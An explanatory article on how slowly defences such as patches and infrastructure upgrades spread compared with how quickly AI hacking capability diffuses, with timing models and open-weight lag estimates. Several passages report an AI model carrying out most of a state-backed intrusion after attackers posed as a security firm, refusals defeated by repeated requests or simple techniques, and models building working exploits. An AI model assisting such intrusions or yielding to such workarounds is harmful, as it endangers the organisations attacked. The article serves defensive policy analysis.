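# Adoption lag of defensive technologies and the spread of AI offensive capability

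## What it means for protection to arrive too late

Adoption lag is the time between the day someone shows that a defence works and the day it is in use where people need it. The delay is an old problem in computer security, public health, and power and water systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more serious, because AI models can now find weaknesses in software and help people attack them, and that ability spreads from the leading developers to everyone else within a limited time. If a defence takes longer to install than the matching attack takes to spread, the attack will work for a period when the defence exists but is mostly not in use.

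The repair for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, came out on 3 December 2025, the day the flaw became public. Within 30 hours, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *React2Shell reflections* (2026), anyone could obtain working code for breaking into unrepaired servers. About a week after disclosure, CyberScoop reported in *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* that half of the exposed systems still lacked the repair and attackers had hit more than 50 organisations. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had given federal agencies until 26 December to install the repair, but moved the deadline two weeks earlier.

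A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a system do something its owner never intended. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the change that removes it. A patch does nothing until someone installs it on the affected machine, so the useful measure is coverage, the share of systems or people that a defence protects at a given date. The exposed share is one minus coverage at the date when attackers can use the matching capability. For React2Shell, coverage was about half after a week, but Amazon's analysts had seen attempted attacks within hours of disclosure, so the exposed share was more than half, and probably much more.

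### Feasible, deployed, timely

Discussions of whether society can protect itself against an attack often treat three questions as one: whether a defence can work, whether the people who need it will deploy it, and whether they will deploy it in time. A confident yes to any one of these is weak evidence about the others.

In 2017 parts of the British health service (NHS) failed to install a security update before attackers struck. Microsoft had issued the relevant Windows updates in March, according to Penningtons' *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, and NHS Digital, the body then responsible for the service's computing, sent critical alerts in March and April. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a computer and demands payment, struck more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched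 or unsupported Windows systems, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), and the NHS had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the update. Before the attack NHS Digital had inspected 88 of England's 236 hospital and care trusts. None passed, but NHS Digital had no power to make them act, and the health department had no formal way to find out whether anyone had followed its advice.

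Prompt patching would have protected the NHS, but it is not always enough. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, began on 17 October 2026, four days before the patches were released. Even administrators who patched immediately had already been exposed for four days. Adoption lag covers only the delay after a working defence exists, so the total delay also includes the time it takes to build one.

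There is an opposite mistake, which is to treat any gap in speed as proof of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes $\tau_{\rm AI}$ for the typical interval between important changes in AI capability reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\rm response}$ for the time society needs to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When

$$\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response},$$

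the next change arrives while people are still dealing with the last one. That sounds alarming, but the paper is careful to add that the inequality does not show existing safeguards to be inadequate. Restrictions already in force may cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a model back until further controls are ready. Nor do attackers reach every exposed system. In December 2026 James Lindsay noted, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks had declined in recent months, even as AI was turning up more vulnerabilities.

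Arguments about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders, also tend to leave out timing. For AI the balance remains uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects a "dangerous transition period" even if AI favours defenders in the long run, for instance by letting programmers prove mathematically that their code is free of whole classes of error (podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*). She reasons that a disaffected teenager can start using a newly released model almost at once, while thousands of American infrastructure operators have to work through very old code on machines that they can update only at certain times. She considers it naive to think that all will be well because AI favours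 defence.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the gap between frontier and widely available models an adaptation buffer. A dangerous AI ability appears first in frontier models, the most capable of the day, which a few developers build on enormous computing clusters and usually run on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and cut off customers. Other developers later match the ability, and sooner or later one of them releases an open-weight model that has it. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

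The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it, even though building the best model in the world gets more expensive every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall to more efficient training algorithms and better hardware. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing; two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that pace, a capability that cost $100 million to reach would cost $1 million after four years. Someone who downloads a finished open-weight model avoids the training cost and pays only to run it. Toner reckons that it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip in a laptop.

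Toner's essay responds to people who want to stop the spread altogether, particularly Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose in a paper to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models. Nuclear nonproliferation works tolerably well because a bomb needs a lot of highly enriched uranium, but Toner asks readers to imagine that the required amount and enrichment fell every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up searching farms, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective, and she expects the same of any attempt to permanently deny the world a fixed level of AI capability.

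Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is limited delay, in which developers keep a new frontier model private for months or years before an open equivalent appears, so that attackers get the capability later. The second is better forecasting, which lets society start preparing sooner, perhaps before the capability has fully arrived. Toner's example is a clear warning from uplift trials, experiments in which developers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous biological task.

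How to use the time is a separate problem. Toner offers some rough suggestions as a non-specialist, including training infrastructure operators, building defensive software with the newest models, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Much of this requires no AI. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses China's experience of Covid-19 to illustrate how much of a long buffer can be wasted. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. The buffer is shorter in AI, where open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, according to the paper.

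Toner allows that the strategy may fail. If AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over AI itself, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances". Preparations could come too late even for a single threat. She worries that infrastructure operators' security practices may prove extremely hard to overhaul, and that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would leave hardly any buffer, because everyone would gain the capability at about the same time.

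### Fixed-capability and frontier threats

All of this applies to dangers that begin at a set level of capability. A model that can help a novice attack the power grid is dangerous even if it has fallen far behind the best in the world, and Toner would call it a fixed-capability target for policy. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are most advanced at the time. Chip export controls can plausibly limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need, but they are useless against a fixed capability that has become cheap, because they cannot stop a person from putting eight chips in a basement.

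Toner excludes the gravest frontier threat, an AI system acting against people, from her argument. She reasons that societies have long practice in coping with criminals who use new tools, but have never had to cope with machines more capable than themselves. Timing also sets this threat apart. When a capability is fixed, defenders can study the danger before attackers have it, using better models than the attackers will get, and a defence that is adequate against that capability stays adequate. Defenders would have no such time to prepare for a frontier system that turned on people, because it would be dangerous from the day it existed, inside the company that built it, and nobody would have a stronger system to use against it.

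Toner accepts that defending with the newest model against attacks by older ones can work in some cases, but only as one part of using the buffer. Some people hope that always doing this will avoid the whole issue, but someone would still have to install the defenses at places such as water plants.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues explain adaptation more systematically. They describe a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on what developers build or release act on the beginning of the chain. Adaptation, as they define it, is everything that reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. It can act at three points, which they illustrate with spear phishing (fraudulent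 messages tailored to one recipient) and attacks on infrastructure.

| Kind of adaptation | Spear phishing | Attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details away from criminals | Agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists; better detection of intrusions |
| Defend: keep the use from causing the initial harm | Train staff, flag suspect messages, restrict access to sensitive files | AI tools that find and patch vulnerabilities; networks for sharing warnings |
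| Remedy: limit the damage after the initial harm | Plant false documents among the real ones | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

Each kind of protection is assessed with the earlier steps taken as given, so the expected damage is $U \times h \times d$, where $U$ is the number of harmful uses, $h$ is the chance that a use causes an initial harm, and $d$ is the average damage that follows such a harm. Halving all three reduces the expected damage to an eighth, provided attackers do not move to less protected targets.

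The three also have separate adoption lags. When WannaCry struck, the infected machines lacked the defence, a patch, so much of the response depended on remedies. The National Audit Office found that staff used pen and paper and WhatsApp instead, and that 20 of the 25 infected acute hospital trusts kept treating urgent cases through the weekend. Luck also helped, since a security researcher found and activated a kill switch that same evening. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally.

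Adaptation is also continuous, since society has to identify a risk, choose a response, implement it, measure the result and start again. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this resilience. They acknowledge that the process can stall even when the danger is well understood, as with measures against smoking, which took decades. They are most worried about permanent harm, because learning from the first failure would be too late. There is little evidence so far on how well any of this would work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

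Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to loss of control, suggesting measures such as human approval for high-stakes decisions and audits of automated ones. But in their example, institutions gradually hand over decisions to AI because it seems efficient. This leaves time to respond, whereas a sudden move by a frontier system might not.

### Why speed matters to strategy

Gradual protection means reducing danger through many separate improvements by many actors. For example, a hospital patches its servers, a city tests its wastewater for viruses, and a utility installs backup power. Toner is somewhat encouraged that so many people can contribute, because success then does not depend on one enormous feat of international coordination. Others doubt that so many actors can finish before dangerous capabilities spread. Some of them conclude that only a decisive act, a single step by one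 actor or a small group, can end the period of greatest danger. They can accept that every gradual defence works and still object that the defences will arrive too late.

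## A basic timing model of the race

The simplest model of the race needs only the speed at which a defence spreads and the time attackers take to gain the matching capability. Its numbers are illustrative, even where they come from real measurements, because the model ignores too much to predict any actual attack.

Suppose that a defence starts to spread at time 0 and that half of the systems needing it have it by time $m$, the median adoption time. Attackers gain the matching capability, all at once, at time $L$. Suppose also that the adoption rate is constant, so that on any given day every system still lacking the defence has the same chance of getting it, however long it has already waited. The number of exposed systems then halves in every period of length $m$, as a radioactive substance does in every half-life. When the attackers are ready, the exposed share is

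$$E(L) = 2^{-L/m}.$$

The share of systems exposed depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $m$. It is half when $L$ equals $m$ and an eighth when $L$ is three times $m$.

Some data support the constant rate. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses the same curve for software patches because several earlier studies had found that patching follows it. The paper models the protected share as $1-e^{-\beta t}$ and sets $\beta$ at 1/144 per day, so half of the systems have the patch after about 100 days.

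| Illustration | Median adoption time $m$ | Attackers ready after $L$ | Exposed share at $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, fast attackers | 43 days | 5 days | 92% |
| Software patch, long buffer | 43 days | 180 days | 5.5% |
| Infrastructure upgrade, long buffer | 5 years | 6 months | 93% |

The 43 days is the median time organisations took to patch a flaw fully in Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 5 days is the average time to exploit that Google's security firm Mandiant found for 2023, down from 63 days in 2018–19, as reported in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. The average has since fallen to about minus 7 days, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). When $L$ is negative, as it was for PHP2Shell, the formula no longer applies and every system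 is exposed. The five years is a made-up figure for equipment that owners seldom replace.

A six-month buffer is ample for the patch but nearly useless for the upgrade. To reduce the exposed share to 5%, defenders need a buffer of about 4.3 median adoption times, which is 186 days for the patch and more than 21 years for the upgrade. Keeping the capability from attackers for another six months would lower the upgrade's exposed share only from 93% to 87%, the same reduction as halving the upgrade's adoption time.

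### Slow starts and long tails

Few defences spread at full speed from the first day. *Windows of Vulnerability*, an early article on the subject, pointed out that cautious organisations test a patch before they install it. Others install it when they get around to it. If protection requires two successive steps of uncertain length, the total time is rarely very short, because both steps would have to go quickly. Coverage then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then speeding up and levelling off.

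Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a defender who has to discover a flaw before patching it. When both steps proceed at the same constant rate $k$, the exposed share after $t$ days is

$$E(t) = (1+kt)\,e^{-kt}.$$

Keeping the median at 43 days makes $k$ about 0.039 per day. On day 5, 98% of systems are then exposed, compared with 92% under the constant rate, so the protected share falls from nearly 8% to less than 2%. For the five-year upgrade, 99% of systems are exposed after six months. The S-shape increases exposure only early on, though. With the median held fixed, a curve that starts later has to climb more steeply, and by day 180 only 0.7% of systems are exposed, compared with 5.5% under the constant rate.

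Both of those late figures are probably too optimistic. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair times were much more common than a constant rate would predict. The data cover how long developers took to fix the code, not how long users took to install the fix, but some owners also install patches very late, and some never do. If a tenth of systems never get the patch and the rest follow the constant rate with a 43-day median, 15% are exposed on day 180, and even an unlimited buffer would not bring the figure below 10%.

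### The area between the curves

The exposed share describes a single date, and attacks go on after it. Imagine a graph with two curves, one for the share of attackers who have the capability and one for the share of systems that have the defence. In the basic model the attackers' curve jumps from zero to 100% at time $L$. From then on, the area between the two curves is

$$\int_L^{\infty} 2^{-t/m}\,dt = \frac{m}{\ln 2}\,2^{-L/m},$$

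which is the average time that a system spends exposed to attackers who are able to exploit it. For the patch with a 5-day buffer it comes to 57 days per system, and with a 180-day buffer to about 3 days. For the infrastructure upgrade it is 6.7 years. The fast-attacker patch and the upgrade had almost the same exposed share at $L$, 92% and 93%, yet the upgrade has more than forty times as much exposure in total.

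Exposure depends on how quickly machines are patched along the way, as well as on who finishes first. Suppose that attackers are ready on day 0 and that two hospital groups both finish patching on day 100. The first group patches 90% of its machines on the first day but cannot patch the rest until day 100. The second patches 10% on the first day and the rest on day 100. Both lose the race by 100 days, but the average machine is exposed for about 11 days in the first group and 90 days in the second.

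The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) called this area the "Window of Exposure" and argued for making it as small as possible. On his graph, the danger grows as news of a flaw spreads, then jumps when someone writes an automatic tool, because the tool is free to copy and people with no skill can use it. The danger falls once a patch is out but never reaches zero.

Attackers also become ready at different times. Lohn and Jackson allowed for this by multiplying the share of systems still unpatched by the share of flaws for which somebody had written an exploit. For flaws that became public before a patch was ready, the exploitable share of systems peaked at 41% on day 55 and was still 8.5% after a year. Cosandal and colleagues also let the number of active attackers change over time, and they add up the attacks from a flaw's creation to its repair.

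### A race over a single flaw

For one flaw on one system, somebody simply gets there first. Let the defender finish at a constant rate $d$ and the attacker at a constant rate $a$, so that they take $1/d$ and $1/a$ days on average. The probability that the defender is first is

$$\int_0^\infty d\,e^{-dt}\,e^{-at}\,dt = \frac{d}{d+a}.$$

Inside the integral, $d\,e^{-dt}$ is the probability density for the defender finishing at time $t$, and $e^{-at}$ is the probability that the attacker has not finished by then. Cosandal and colleagues apply the formula to the race to discover a flaw. If the defender needs 20 days on average and the attacker needs 60, the defender wins three times out of four.

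If AI makes both sides $s$ times faster, the defender's probability of winning becomes $sd/(sd+sa)$, and $s$ cancels. At ten times the speed, the defender takes 2 days and the attacker takes 6, and the defender still wins three times out of four. The claim that equal acceleration doesn't change the balance between attack and defence is therefore correct in this model.

The number of successful attacks depends on how many races occur as well as the odds in each, and AI can increase the number of races. When Yun and colleagues quadrupled the rates at which flaws are discovered, exploited and repaired, the typical backlog of open flaws stayed the same, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Speeding up all three equally can do more damage than this if defenders fall behind on repairs or if a flaw under attack attracts more attackers.

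### A delay that AI does not shorten

The speed-up stops cancelling if part of the defender's work takes a fixed time. Let the defender need $F + V/s$ days, where $V$ is work that AI accelerates, such as writing and checking a patch, and $F$ is a wait that AI does not shorten. The attacker needs $A/s$ days. The defender finishes first only if

$$F + \frac{V}{s} < \frac{A}{s}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s < \frac{A-V}{F}.$$

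If $A = 63$ days, Mandiant's average for 2018–19, and we use invented values of $V = 20$ and $F = 10$, the defender wins as long as $s$ is below 4.3.

| Common speed-up $s$ | Defender needs | Attacker needs | Defender's lead | Chance of being first if times vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 63 days | 33 days | 65% |
| 2 | 20 days | 31.5 days | 11.5 days | 55% |
| 4 | 15 days | 15.75 days | 0.75 days | 40% |
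| 10 | 12 days | 6.3 days | −5.7 days | 16% |

The last column combines the fixed wait with the random race. It keeps $F$ at 10 days but treats $V/s$ and $A/s$ as averages around which the actual times vary, with $d = 1/V$ and $a = 1/A$. The defender's chance is then

$$e^{-asF}\,\frac{d}{d+a}.$$

The exponential is the chance that the attacker does not finish during the fixed wait, and the fraction is the defender's chance of winning the ordinary race that follows. In this version, the defender's overall chance of winning falls with every increase in $s$ instead of dropping suddenly at 4.3, and it goes below one half when $s$ is about 2.6.

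In this model, speed itself can favour attack even if AI is no better at attacking than at defending. Acceleration shortens every part of the race except $F$, so eventually that fixed wait decides the outcome. With the same numbers, halving $F$ would raise the limit from 4.3 to 8.6, while cutting $V$ to zero would raise it only to 6.3, so a defender who could write patches instantly would still lose to attackers who had become seven times faster.

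In this model, the defender is never more than $F$ days late (ten in this example), however fast both sides become. Whether a ten-day delay is tolerable depends on how much attackers can do in that time, which increases as they get faster.

Clinical trials are an example of $F$, because researchers must follow volunteers long enough to see whether a vaccine protects them and whether side effects appear. Official approval can add another wait. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that patching disrupts operations in hospitals and public utilities. Operators may therefore have to wait for a maintenance window, a planned period when they can take equipment out of service. If a plant has one window every three months, the average wait for a patch that arrives on a random day is a month and a half.

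Some of this delay is avoidable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises companies to work out which checks on a new patch are critical and which are "the result of bureaucratic inertia". Companies check patches because a careless update can take down the system it was meant to protect, but better testing tools could shorten these checks. $F$ is fixed only in the sense that faster AI does not automatically reduce it.

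Lohn and Jackson (2022) tried a similar experiment with measured delays in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, the policy report that accompanies their technical paper. They supposed that AI could write both patches and exploits instantly while people installed patches at the usual pace. On day 100, 30% more systems were exposed than without the new technology. Their model treats installation as a constant rate rather than a fixed wait, but the effect is the same because AI does not speed it up. Installing patches five times faster lowered peak exposure by about 25%, roughly twice the gain from writing them instantly. The estimates rest on old data, including a 2015 study of installation times, and Lohn and Jackson caution that even the structure of their models is uncertain, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than the percentages.

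### What the model leaves out

The model measures time from when a defence begins to spread, but defenders sometimes have warning before the capability appears. Apache, which maintains the software affected by the Log4Shell flaw, learned of the flaw on 24 November 2021 and had a patch ready when it made the problem public on 9 December. About 80% of flaws have a patch by the day they become public, according to Lohn and Jackson. Warnings can also concern a whole type of attack. On 22 June 2026, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, from five allied English-speaking countries, urged company boards to act within months, not years. An organisation that runs tests in advance shortens $F$, and one that installs a defence early gains the whole warning period as extra buffer. However, releasing a software patch can also alert attackers,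 who compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

The exposed share also counts a power station and a home computer as one system each, though they differ in importance. Suppose 5% of systems account for half of the possible damage. In the example with 92% of systems exposed on day 5, the exposed systems account for a little under half of the possible damage if the important ones patch first, and 96% if they patch last. The higher figure may be closer to the truth where the important systems belong to the hospitals and utilities that find patching hardest.

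Attackers also face delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models when developers should release powerful AI, distinguishes the day someone obtains a model from the day that person can use it effectively. If the attacker also has a fixed wait, $G$, then the side with the shorter fixed wait wins once both sides become fast enough, so acceleration can favour the defender when $G$ is longer than $F$. For most software attacks, $G$ is unlikely to be longer than $F$. Lohn and Jackson leave out the time it takes to spread an exploit because it can already be so short. An attack that requires physical materials or recruits may have a much longer wait.

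Finally, the model stops when the attacker gets in, although the damage depends heavily on what happens next. It covers the "defend" stage of Bernardi and colleagues' scheme but leaves out "remedy". A hospital that can restore its records from a backup overnight may fare better after a long exposure than a hospital without backups does after a short one. Patching also does not undo an intrusion. If an attacker breaks in on day 8 and the owner patches the system on day 10, it counts as protected even though the attacker is still inside.

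## How AI offensive capability reaches attackers

The day attackers become ready, $L$ in the timing model, depends on who they are and how they get a capable model. An intelligence agency that steals a model from its developer could have it before the public does, while a petty criminal may have to wait for an equivalent that is free to download.

### Cheaper training

The slowest route is for each group to train a model of its own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why more groups can afford to do so every year. They write a model's performance $p$ as

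$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big),$$

where $i$ is the developer's spending on computing, $f_h$ gives the number of operations that the money buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance that those operations achieve. Cheaper chips raise $f_h$ and better algorithms raise $f_a$. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less over time, which they call the access effect, and a fixed budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The improvement that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest developer build a better one, so a capability can spread widely without the leader losing its lead.

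The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years. Actual costs fell by a similar amount, with the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test dropping from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

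Leading AI developers can also pull further ahead, because they keep raising their spending and no longer publish their best algorithms. Their advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which software had nearly mastered by the early 2000s. Some kinds of hacking may have a ceiling too. Once a model can reliably break into an unpatched server, a better model adds little against that server.

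Running a trained model gets cheaper too. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

### Routes that avoid the training cost

Most attackers will never train a model. The simplest alternative is to download an open-weight one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models for hacking ability. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. An attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

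Developers can add safeguards before they publish a model's weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques still defeated the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but even if the safeguards are stronger than they report, people who run an open-weight model themselves can undo its refusal training.

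Attackers who misuse a hosted frontier model don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) describes how a Chinese government hacking group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets in 2025. The hackers pretended to work for a security firm and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless. By Anthropic's account, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work. The attack succeeded against a small number of the targets. Attackers can misuse a hosted model this way only while they can deceive the company that runs it.

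Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer copy an ability instead of developing it independently. There is little evidence on how much it speeds the spread of hacking skill. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best US models completed 28.5. But in 41 exploit-writing tasks, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best US models did in 20. The news site The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for the gap, since a distilled model learns only from what the stronger model produces, and safeguards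 on closed models often block exploits. If that is the reason, safeguards slow the spread of the skill as well as its direct misuse. Any delay was short, however, because GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits a month later.

Theft would give an attacker the newest model, even one its developer had decided not to release. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal models, but they do not estimate how likely this is. A thief would have good reason to keep the model secret, so theft probably brings $L$ forward for a few capable attackers and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

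### Measuring the open-weight lag

Researchers estimate the length of the adaptation buffer from the open-weight lag, which is the number of months since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model.

AISI tested models on 70 hacking tasks, the easiest suited to a technical person who knows little about security and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on these networks, nearly seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. From these results, AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker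 evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no one defending them during the test.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI combined the results of several benchmarks using a statistical method, inspired by exam scoring, that accounts for the difficulty of each task.

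Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured models' offensive ability by how long the tasks they can complete take a human expert. Ten security professionals helped estimate the time for each task, and the researchers then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the best models in early 2026, it was about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the best models. Since 2024, the best models' task length has doubled every 5.7 months, so a model that far behind would manage tasks about half as long.

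Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in October 2026 on a cyber index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and that it scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. In general ability, the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI measured this gap by finding, for each day in that period, the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

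*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag on 17 benchmarks as the number of months between the first closed model to pass a given score threshold and the first open model to pass it. It reports a lag about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, as on public ones.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 70 separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
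| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks, US government | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Hacking tasks timed by professionals | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch's general index | best on each day | 4 months |
| Public general benchmarks | first past each threshold | 4–6 months |
| Private general benchmarks | first past each threshold | 8–10 months |

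### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they cover different models and tasks, but differences in method probably matter more. CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's two indices show a longer one. The trend is unclear for the same reasons. AISI found that the lag shrank after 2025, whereas *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came close to the frontier.

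Estimates of how far open models lag can differ by months depending on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch's general figure counts an open model as caught up if the data cannot clearly separate the two. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher raises the lag from four months to six. Epoch also averages the lag over every day, including days when the best open model had been out for some time, while AISI measures the time between release dates.

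Public benchmarks probably overstate the ability of open models, because some developers train towards the benchmarks more aggressively. CAISI found a possible example in GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private. Private tests, however, may overstate how far open models lag, since outside companies often host the models for those tests and may run them slightly wrong. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it did not tune them for the tests.

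All these measurements show how old a closed model has to be for today's open models to match it, but defenders want to know when open models will match today's closed ones. These two lags can differ greatly after a sudden advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected users in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI warns that its measured lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

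An open model can acquire a dangerous ability before it performs as well overall as the closed model that had the ability first. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview was less than five months earlier, although GLM-5.3 was further behind overall on Epoch's index. Their assessment comes from a competitor, but in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases.

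Unreleased models make the true lag between leading models and their open equivalents longer than the measured one. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading developers sometimes keep their best models private. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open equivalent follows in September. The measured lag is five months, but the capability existed for eight months before the open model appeared. The extra three months help defenders only if the company warns them or lets them use the model.

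The disagreement about the lag matters more for some defences than for others. In the basic timing model, a patch that has a median adoption time of 43 days and starts to spread when the closed model appears leaves 14% of systems exposed after four months and 3% after seven. For an infrastructure upgrade with a five-year median, the figures are 95% and 92%, so a better estimate of the lag would hardly change the outlook.

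### Having a model and using it

None of these measurements gives the date of an attack. As Commey points out, a group may first need time to find an adequate substitute for a closed model. It must then wait $G$ before it can use the substitute effectively.

Lack of skill used to be a large part of that wait. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, revisits an earlier experiment in which novices and more technical people attempted a set of hacking exercises. Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but the chatbots made no statistically significant difference and almost nobody solved the harder exercises. The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves, using the models available in April 2026.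 It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators' instructions showed no real security knowledge, and they had to do little besides deal with frozen programs. Within about eight months, the skill needed had fallen from more than most technical users had to roughly the ability to install a program. Real targets may still be harder, since nobody was defending the exercises.

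Attackers need money more than time to obtain infrastructure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) prices an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip at roughly $40,000, but attackers can rent computing power. The same paper classifies attackers by how long they pursue a goal, including preparation. Its shortest categories are under a day and one to seven days, because AI may shorten an operation that much. More patient attackers can study a target, wait for a good moment and recover from failed attempts.

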